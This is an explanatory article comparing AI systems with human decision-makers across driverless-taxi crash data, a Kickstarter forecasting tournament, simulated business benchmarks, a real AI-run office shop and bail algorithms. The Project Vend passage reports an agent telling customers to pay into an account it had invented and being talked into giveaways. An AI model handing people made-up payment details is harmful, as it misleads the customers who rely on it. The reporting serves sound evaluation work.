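Nearly half of the injury crashes that remain are front-to-rear. An independent IIHS study suggests this is because careful driving does less to prevent crashes that someone else causes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports up to the end of 2024 and found 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes that involved a driverless Waymo and were serious enough to count. In 13 of them, the other vehicle ran into the Waymo. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than people do (interval 63% to 98%). Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars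 from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but that interval runs from 65% less to 3% more.

The IIHS study estimated that Waymo's overall crash rate over about 50 million miles was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%. There were too few crashes to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers on most individual crash types. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had, but the interval ran from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many.

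### Building the human rate

Nobody assigned trips to Waymo or to people at random, so the comparison is only as reliable as the estimate of the human crash rate. Waymo's researchers start with state police records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Then they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

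NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the human injury crash rate from police reports by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

A comparison can also mislead if it uses different units for taxis and human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A taxi company's figures count crashes per mile driven by its own cars, so the human figure has to count crashed vehicles too. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first number would make human drivers look about 1.7 times as safe as they are.

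The choice of human rate matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's page gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. The two sources differ by a factor of five there, but by only about 1.45 in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which is roughly what the correction for unreported crashes would produce. Much of the remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes from geography, because the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area and Waymo's human rate is weighted towards dense streets. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the city. Measured against Teoh and colleagues' figure, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 per million miles would still be lower, but by only 47%. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that a person might never report, but it shows how much the size of the advantage depends on the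 benchmark.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Fatal crashes are much rarer than injuries, so a fleet with no fatal crashes may not have driven enough miles to show that its rate is low. If a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles with no fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

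In the IIHS study, for example, Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles, so the upper bound on their rate was 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times that of human drivers. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

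The same arithmetic gives the number of miles that a fleet needs to drive. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used it in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, to argue against relying on test drives. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, their human benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a single death just to show that it is no worse than people.

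Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. Over 5 billion miles, people would cause about 54 deaths at that rate, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 43. Chance would often produce a gap almost that large. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test driving them before selling them. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

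Waymo had driven just under 275 million miles as of June 2026 and, according to Waymo (2026), drives more than 4 million a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July. But that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo counts every crash in which something touches its moving car, whoever is at fault, so a death like this one belongs in the count even if no driver could have prevented it. With one death, the upper bound on the death rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance rises to 435 million miles.

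Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test deaths separately. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). A fleet in Boston would therefore need 8.4 times as many miles without a fatal crash as a fleet in Memphis to pass the same test against local drivers. For now, the evidence on deaths is indirect. Serious injuries have fallen sharply, and a fleet that avoids most of them probably avoids many deaths too.

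### Disputes over the count

Much of the data comes from Waymo itself. Federal rules require the crash reports, and NHTSA can investigate gaps in them, but Waymo supplies the mileage. The true mileage would have to be less than a fifth of the published figure to cancel out an 82% reduction. Other kinds of evidence are also consistent with Waymo's data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The insurer Swiss Re led the claims study with Waymo, so it is only partly independent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. This method can't measure how often the cars crash, but the results are consistent with the large drop at intersections.

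The independent check has a weakness too, because it relied on the researchers' judgment. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, so Teoh and colleagues judged from each written account whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes, and they call the procedure subjective and too slow to continue as fleets grow.

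Critics who suspect that Waymo picks easy conditions are partly right, since its cities get little or no snow and its cars had hardly used freeways. But the human crash rate used for comparison comes from the same cities and also leaves out freeways. Within those cities, Waymo drives more than people do in dense areas and late at night, when crashes are common. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that people who drove at Waymo's places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. The 82% reduction in injury crashes includes this adjustment, and without it the reduction would be about 69% to 75%. The effect of speed is less certain, because nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to adjust for this.

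These results don't carry over to snowy cities or to other companies' software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

The human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo's rate is lower than the average driver's but not necessarily lower than a careful driver's. Insurance data allow one tougher comparison, with people driving recent car models, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Calculating a rate for sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, which no one records.

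Waymo's cars can also get information from a remote employee in confusing situations. The crash count therefore measures a service that includes those employees. It can't show how the software would perform alone, so it doesn't prove that machines can do without people, although this distinction hardly matters to passengers.

Empty cars lower the injury count because nobody is inside to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in crashes had no occupants. This can't explain most of the gap, since airbags also deploy in empty cars, and airbag crashes fell by a similar amount.

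A driverless taxi service can have a good average safety record and still have a serious fault. If a software error caused one more serious crash, Waymo's reduction in such crashes would fall only from 95% to 93%. NHTSA collects crash reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, which requires reading individual cases. Federal investigators are examining one such case, in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Single crashes have ended programmes. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023.

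Waymo also changes its software during the count and pools the data from all versions. An earlier edition of its page gives 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so more than a third of the current total dates from the first half of 2026. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet has two or three injury crashes weekly. If a new release doubled that number, the company could notice within about a month. Serious crashes happen about once every five months, so a doubling of those could go unnoticed for years.

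### What office decisions lack

Researchers can check whether driverless taxis outperform human drivers because almost everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, and because the cars make millions of similar trips. A crash is usually obvious right away, and police records give a crash rate for human drivers on the same streets. Researchers can compare the two rates without knowing the right move at any given intersection.

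A company deciding whether to open a second warehouse has little of this. It may agree on profit as the measure, but it faces the choice perhaps once in ten years and then waits several years for the result. It has no record of how a hundred other managers did in the same situation. A government that changes its sick-pay rules has the same difficulties, and its citizens also disagree about what a good result would be.

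Routine office work is closer to driving. A firm that approves thousands of expense claims a month has plenty of similar cases, and an audit can find mistakes within weeks. But few firms audit enough claims to know how often their own staff get them wrong. A firm that wants to compare AI with its staff has to measure that error rate while people are still doing the work.

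## Choosing ventures and running companies

Companies rarely make big decisions, so researchers comparing AI with managers need a way to collect many comparable decisions. Some ask models and people to pick which of dozens of new ventures will succeed, judging them all at the same time. Others let agents run simulated companies, which researchers can restart as often as they need. A few have given an agent a small real shop to run.

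### The Kickstarter tournament

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well models and people predict fundraising on Kickstarter, a website where inventors ask the public to fund products not yet on the market. The researchers picked 30 American technology projects that had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, models and people judged which projects would raise the most. The researchers publicly archived the predictions before anyone knew the results, so this was a prospective test, like ForecastBench.

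Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 wrote from the campaign pages. The summaries described the product, the team and the risks but left out the money raised so far and the backers' comments.

The 19 models compared the 30 projects two at a time. For each pair, a model wrote a short analysis and then picked the project it expected to raise more. It saw every pair twice, once in each order, in case it favoured whichever project came first. Each model therefore made 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons.

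One human group was 346 managers with experience of evaluating business alternatives, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each manager compared only three pairs of projects, and the researchers pooled the answers into one ranking. The other group was three investors with MBA training and backgrounds in fields such as investment banking, consulting and venture capital. Each investor ranked all 30 projects from printed sheets, on camera, without AI or a search engine.

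### From pairs to a ranking

Counting each project's wins turns the comparisons into a ranking. For example, four invented projects make 12 comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders, and each project appears in six. Suppose a model always picks the 3D printer and prefers the bike lamp to the heated mug in both orders. When it compares the plant sensor with the lamp or the mug, it picks whichever comes first.

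| Project | Wins out of 6 | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printer | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bike lamp | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Plant sensor | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Heated mug | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The main score is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank, and n is the number of projects, then without ties it is

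ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here that gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0 on average, and an exactly reversed one scores −1. The model also put five of the six pairs in the right order, or 83%.

With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 means the typical project is about six places from its true rank. The typical error is about nine places at a correlation of 0.45 and about twelve with random ranking.

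| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column shows the total raised by the top five projects in each ranking, divided by the total raised by the five most successful projects. On this measure, the managers beat all three investors and did about as well as the leading models, even though they were barely better than chance at ordering pairs of projects.

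The two measures can disagree because a rank correlation gives a swap at the top of the ranking the same weight as a swap lower down. In the four-project example, the model swapped second and third place. Suppose it had instead ranked the printer first and the lamp second, but the lamp raised $200,000 and the printer $20,000. The correlation would still be 0.8, but an investor with money for one project would have backed the printer, which raised a tenth as much as the lamp.

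### How far the result reaches

The advantage over the managers is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Csaszar and colleagues describe the best human as right about three times in five, but their results put the figure at 67%, or about two in three.

Gemini was the best of 19 models, so some of its lead is probably luck, but the average model still scored 0.51, slightly above the best of the three investors. A second, preregistered test with 26 other projects produced somewhat lower correlations, and the leading models from the first test again did well. No people took part, so nobody knows whether their scores would have fallen too.

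The managers are a weak comparison group. They made about 1,040 judgements for 870 comparisons, so most comparisons had only one judge, who had seen six of the 30 projects. Each manager received $7.50 and a small chance of a bonus for finishing in the top 10%. A manager who guessed on all three pairs had a one-in-eight chance of getting them all right, so winning the bonus depended about as much on luck as on care.

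The investors are a better comparison, but there were only three of them, and they used a different method. Each ranked the whole list directly, while a model's ranking averaged hundreds of separate analyses, which removes a lot of random error. An investor would need fourteen and a half hours to make 870 comparisons at one minute each. This difference makes it hard to tell whether the model has better judgement or just benefits from averaging more analyses, but a company choosing between an afternoon of an investor's time and a cheap batch of model calls can reasonably ignore it.

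People also had less information than they would at work. An investor who opened the real campaign page would see the photographs, the prices and the amount raised so far. That amount is probably an excellent guide to the final total. Removing it made the test harder and fairer, but it also made the score weak evidence of how an investor with a web browser would compare with a model.

The share of top-five funds is based on even less evidence than the correlation. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the most successful one raised about 41% of the top five's total. An evaluator who left it out would lose most of those 41 points, so the managers' 85% and the best investor's 50% may depend on only one or two projects.

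Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that fundraising is an incomplete proxy for how well a venture does. A Kickstarter campaign can raise a lot of money and still deliver late, lose money on every unit or never deliver. For a venture investor, even the most promising of 30 companies can be a bad investment if its shares cost too much. Nobody in the tournament had to decide whether to invest, how much, or on what terms.

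Combining rankings didn't help much. Adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Pooling all the models, all the people or everyone together also did worse than Gemini alone. Only combining Gemini's ranking with GPT-5 Mini's did better, at 0.77, and that gain could easily be due to chance. The researchers averaged finished rankings, which is different from letting a person and a model work on a ranking together.

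The best model is also a harsh standard for judging a team, because nobody knew beforehand which model that would be. A company that chose by general reputation might have picked one of Anthropic's Claude models, which were among the strongest on common tests but finished near the bottom of the models here. The models' rankings in the first test correlated moderately with their rankings in the second (0.54), so a company could learn something by running its own tournament on past cases, provided the models had not seen the results.

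Some strategy scholars doubt that any such test assesses strategy, because they think the best strategies rest on new theories of how a market could work, which existing data can't supply. Csaszar and colleagues concede that their results don't refute this, since Kickstarter projects come with standard information and quick feedback. The evaluators also couldn't influence what happened to the projects, as a manager running a company can. To study decisions that affect later events, researchers have mostly used simulations.

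### Simulated businesses with a known best answer

The simulated businesses of Fish and colleagues allow the most exact scoring because their best actions have been computed. In the procurement task, the agent gets a budget and a list of deals on equipment but isn't told how useful each product is. After each purchase plan, it learns only how many workers the plan would support. Products fall into categories that are useful only together, and the number of workers is the geometric mean of the category totals. If two categories have totals of 16 and 4, the plan supports √(16 × 4) = 8 workers, but if both totals are 10, it supports 10. The agent therefore has to discover which products are good while keeping the categories in balance.

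In scheduling, the agent assigns workers to tasks without knowing which workers suit which tasks. An assignment has a problem wherever a worker and a task would both be better matched with each other than with their current matches. At the hardest level, there are 50 workers and 50 tasks, and the agent sees at most five such problems per round. In pricing, the agent sets prices for up to ten products while customers' sensitivity to price changes over time in a pattern the agent could learn to predict.

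These are the scores at the hardest level, where 100 is the best possible result:

| Model | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

The newest of these models is already a year old. Even then, procurement was close to solved, but in pricing, Gemini 3 Pro Preview missed 28% of the available profit over the last 50 rounds, and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1.

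A scheduling score of zero means no better than a random assignment, so GPT-5 could score 90.5 without finding a problem-free assignment in any of its 12 attempts. All three scores measure the distance from perfect play, and none shows whether a human purchasing manager would have come closer.

### A battery company and 249 students

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) does compare AI with people. It uses Back Bay Battery, a business school strategy simulation in which the player manages a battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new type brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two.

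The hard part is deciding when to invest in the new battery. Foreign competition starts to reduce sales of the established battery around the fourth year. The new one needs several years of research before customers want it, but then its sales can grow very fast. A player who ignores it ends up with a shrinking company, while one who spends too much on it too early runs out of profit to fund the research. Players lose their jobs if they run losses for three years in a row or if their sales forecasts are badly off.

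Models might have read about the simulation during training. When the researchers asked six models how to win it, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. So the researchers renamed the company, technologies and customers, and rewrote the introduction. None of the six models gave useful advice when asked about the renamed company.

The human scores came from 249 MBA students at a leading American business school, and only each student's first full run counted. Several models from early 2025 beat the students' average, with OpenAI's o3-mini scoring highest. Later, stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below the students' average.

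This reversal depends heavily on how the researchers defined success. Their score combines total profit P, total revenue R and final-year revenue from the new battery N. They scale each from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best and take the average:

score = (P + R + N) / 3

A player with the highest profit but low scores on the other two measures (P = 1, R = 0.3 and N = 0) would score 0.43 overall, while one with 0.7 on all three would score 0.7. On profit alone, the first player would rank higher. GPT-5 played much like the first player. It earned high profits from the established battery and neglected the new one, and in one run it decided to "pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC was the new battery's disguised name).

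Different goals don't fully explain the later models' low scores. Neither the students nor the models were told whether to aim for profit or growth, so a profit-seeking model had not misread its instructions. But when the researchers told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still scored below what the lighter models had achieved with the open-ended instructions. Under the new instruction, the lighter models spent so much on the new battery that the simulation fired them early. A version without firing produced similar results to the original, so the firing rules alone don't explain the later models' low scores either.

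The students are an imperfect benchmark, as Allen and McDonald acknowledge. Their course covered this kind of technological change, which gave them a hint about what was coming. They also played at home with no grade at stake, and some of the later students may have used AI despite instructions not to.

Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Fish and colleagues. GPT-5 was far better than its predecessors at buying equipment and scheduling workers, where it had one stated goal and quick feedback. At the battery company, it had no stated goal, and spending on research brought returns only years later. Companies make many decisions of both kinds, so a model's good record on scheduling is a poor reason to let it set the research budget.

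### Five hundred days as chief executive

In CEO-Bench, agents wait longer for results and have many more choices to make. Researchers at Princeton University built the test around NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent runs it for 500 simulated days, and the score is the cash left at the end. If the balance drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

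A simulated week goes roughly like this:

1. The agent queries the company's database and reads a simulated social network for complaints, competitors' announcements and economic news.
2. It writes and runs code to set prices, usage limits and advertising, and to divide spending between product development, servers and customer support.
3. It negotiates with business customers, who start by offering less than they are willing to pay, reply after unpredictable delays and stop answering if the talks drag on.
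4. The simulator moves forward a week. Customers join, pay, complain or cancel, and a competitor may raise the quality that they expect.

The agent keeps a notes file, but the researchers clear the rest of its working memory every week. It can't see what customers are willing to pay or how satisfied they are. Each customer requires a minimum quality at any given price and cancels at the next bill if no plan meets it.

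The delay between spending and income makes it hard to tell a good decision from a bad one. Suppose advertising costs $60 per new customer, and each monthly bill brings in $20 after costs. If a share c of customers cancels before each new bill, a customer brings in about 20/c dollars in total. At a cancellation rate of 25%, that is $80, so the advertising is profitable. At 40%, it is $50, and the company loses $10 on each new customer. The agent pays the $60 at once but learns the cancellation rate only as the bills come due. By then it may have spent $60 each on thousands more customers.

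Each of the 16 models in the current results had three runs:

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $71,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 3 | $64,000 |
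| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 3 | $60,000 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 of 3 | $54,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $44,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 3 | $38,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
| GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 each | 0 |
| Fixed rule without a language model | – | $15.8 million |

Only three of the 16 models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with.

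The last column overstates how well the models would do for a real owner, who can't keep the best of three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two, both times around day 190. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt but lost most of the money, so which model is the better chief executive depends on how much risk the owner can bear. Three runs are far too few to estimate how often either would fail.

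The fixed rule keeps prices constant, concentrates on one group of customers and adjusts server capacity to recent use. Its result is less impressive than it looks because the designers tried 24 versions on the same simulated market that the agents faced and reported the best one. They also had it advertise through the most effective channel for that group, which the agents had to discover for themselves. So a simple plan could have beaten every agent in this market, but a newcomer without inside knowledge might not have found it.

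The results don't include any human players, so they can't show that agents run companies worse than people do. Experienced managers might go bankrupt too. The researchers estimate that the most anyone could earn is about $2.2 billion, which would mean that the best agent earned about 0.6% of the maximum. They reached this loose estimate by cutting their first total roughly in half to allow for delays and lost customers.

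The agents' records help explain why some did better than others. Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plan and spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular groups of customers. Claude Opus 4.7 reacted to trouble by cutting costs and waiting, which preserved some cash but never built a business. The software around the model also mattered. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse inside Claude Code and Codex, two popular coding tools, where they took fewer actions per simulated day.

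The figures have also changed a great deal between versions of the test. The Decoder reported earlier results in which Claude Fable 5 ended with $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million, all beating the fixed rule. In the current results, no model beats it, and GPT-5.5 ends with $33,000.

### A shop with real customers

In the second version of Vending-Bench, a vending-machine simulation from Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into an average of about $5,700 over a simulated year, across five runs. Once the agent has found suppliers and products that work, profits come more steadily than in CEO-Bench. A language model plays the suppliers, which is one weakness of the simulation. According to The Decoder, the CEO-Bench researchers avoided using a language model this way because it can reward an agent for unrealistic promises.

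In Project Vend, which began in spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic also had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. The shop started with about $1,000 and was worth less than $800 about a month later.

Some of the mistakes were bad business decisions. The agent didn't accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. People also talked it into discounts, including one for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

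In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better tools for tracking costs and stock mostly ended the weekly losses. The agent was still easy to talk into bad deals. When *The Wall Street Journal* had a similar machine in its newsroom that year, reporters persuaded the agent to give its goods away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

CEO-Bench probably wouldn't reveal losses like these, because its customers follow formulas for price and quality and never claim to be entitled to a free games console. However, many of the real customers were testing the agent for fun, which rarely happens in an ordinary corner shop. No human manager ran either shop under the same conditions, so although a person would surely have taken the $100, we don't know how much profit a person would have made from the same fridge.

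### Replays and real payoffs

Researchers can replay a simulated company from a saved point to test the effect of raising the subscription price from $20 to $25. The result is only as accurate as the simulator's rules. If the simulator assumes that 10% of customers leave after the increase, revenue rises by 12.5%, since 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125. But if 25% of real customers would leave, revenue would fall by about 6%. Every run would show the increase raising revenue, and more runs would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong price. The CEO-Bench simulation also reduces the product to a single quality score and leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance.

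A test in a real shop involves real customers and real profits and losses, but it can't show what would have happened under different decisions. If an agent raises the price in June and sales fall, the cause may be the price, the holidays or a new café across the street. For small, frequent decisions such as pricing, the owner can randomly assign each week to the agent or a human manager and compare the results, as long as one week's prices don't affect the next week's sales. This method doesn't work for a decision that can't be repeated many times, such as whether to open a second shop.

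The rankings in the Kickstarter tournament can be checked against the money the projects actually raised, without a replay, because nobody acted on the rankings and so they couldn't change the results. A venture fund's choices are harder to check because its money affects how a company does, and the fund never learns how the companies it turned down would have done with that money.

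## Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never sees what the defendant would have done if released. Bail decisions are still one of the best ways to compare people with machines, because American judges make millions of them a year and courts record what released defendants do next. Most of the machines in this research are statistical formulas, which psychologists were comparing with experts long before language models existed.

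### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. The formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

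In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even "improper" linear models, whose weights nobody had fitted to data, often beat experts. The simplest version puts every factor on the same scale and adds them with equal weights. One of Dawes's examples predicted how happy a marriage was from how often the couple made love minus how often they argued. To build such a formula, someone still has to know which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

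The main explanation is that people are inconsistent. Write an expert's judgement as J = C + N, where C is the part that follows from the facts on file in the same way every time, and N is everything else, such as mood, fatigue or the case that came before. If N has nothing to do with C or with the outcome, then

corr(J, outcome) = corr(C, outcome) / √(1 + v)

where v is the variance of N divided by the variance of C. Suppose C has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome and v is 0.5. The expert's actual judgements then have a correlation of only 0.41, so a formula that copies C predicts better than the expert it copies.

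This works only if N is noise. N may also reflect something important that the expert noticed and the file leaves out, in which case the formula discards useful information. Much of the argument over bail is about whether noise or useful information is more common.

### New York's judges and their missing outcomes

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant outright, require money as a condition of release, or order detention. The judge is supposed to predict what the defendant would do if released, not decide whether the defendant is guilty.

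*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City's judges with an algorithm that makes the same prediction, using data on 758,027 defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so "crime" in the paper's main New York results means a missed court date.

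Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those missed a court date. The other 26.4% have no outcome on record because they were in jail and couldn't miss one. This is the selective labels problem, which also affects lenders and employers. It is worse than ordinary missing data because the judges chose whose outcomes would be missing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model trained on released defendants estimates the risk of people whom a judge already considered safe enough to release. Its estimates may be wrong for the defendants whom judges detained.

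The New York algorithm adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Kleinberg and colleagues trained it on one set of cases and tested it on 110,938 others. New York's judges had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the study compared the algorithm with judges who had some statistical help.

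For the riskiest 1% of defendants, the algorithm predicted a 62.6% chance of a missed court date. Judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. The judges may have failed to see the risk, or seen it and decided that only a higher risk justified jail. A single judge's record isn't enough to tell which.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If judges jailed people in order of risk, the second group would have jailed the riskiest people whom the first group released. All the extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about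 a third did.

This comparison also avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because everyone the most lenient judges released has an outcome on record. The researchers started with those defendants, let the algorithm choose some of them to jail, and subtracted the missed court dates of those it jailed from the total. They then compared the result with the second group of judges' results.

| Who chose the extra people to jail | Extra people jailed per 1,000 defendants | Fall in missed court dates |
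|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth of judges | 66 | 9.9% |
| Algorithm that predicts missed court dates | 66 | 20.1% |
| Same algorithm, stopping at the judges' result | 28 | 9.9% |
| Algorithm that predicts judges' decisions | 66 | 13.4% |
| Same algorithm, stopping at the judges' result | 47 | 9.9% |

The most lenient judges might have been unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the data, in which case the algorithm's results would reflect their skill. If so, the people they released should have been safer than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this and found almost no difference.

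The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that the judges were inconsistent. The researchers trained a second algorithm to predict whether judges would jail someone, without showing it who had missed court. It learned the judges' usual pattern and left out whatever made them depart from it in a particular case. It did better than the judges, so on average those departures made their decisions worse. Part of the gain could have come from averaging many judges' opinions, but algorithms trained to copy individual judges also did better than the judges they copied.

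Logistic regression, a simpler formula, also beat the judges, though the more complex algorithm's gain was 25% larger. As in Dawes's work, much of the benefit came from applying any reasonable rule the same way every time.

### Releasing people whom judges jailed

The comparison above only considers jailing more people. A court that wanted to jail fewer would need to know how the defendants now in jail would behave if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. They then ranked all defendants by predicted risk and simulated a policy of jailing those with the highest risk first.

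Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the algorithm released the same share of defendants as the judges did, it would cut missed court dates by 24.7%, from about 113 to 85 per 1,000 defendants. Or it could jail 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Using data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties, they estimated in a 2017 working paper that the algorithm could reduce crime by 18.8% or jail 24.5% fewer people, counting new arrests as well as missed court dates as "crime".

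These figures are less secure than the ones in the table, because they depend on the filled-in outcomes. The researchers give the example of a gang tattoo. If judges never release young defendants who have one, and the data don't record tattoos, the good behaviour of the young defendants who are released makes the jailed ones look safer than they are.

A common alternative to filling in outcomes is inverse-propensity weighting, which depends on a similar assumption. It estimates the value of a new policy from the cases in which the old decision-maker happened to do what the new policy would have done:

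V = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[π(xᵢ) = aᵢ] yᵢ / eᵢ

Here n is the number of cases, aᵢ is what the judge did in case i, and π(xᵢ) is what the new policy would do given the recorded facts xᵢ. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. The outcome is yᵢ, and eᵢ is the propensity, the probability that judges take action aᵢ in cases with recorded facts xᵢ.

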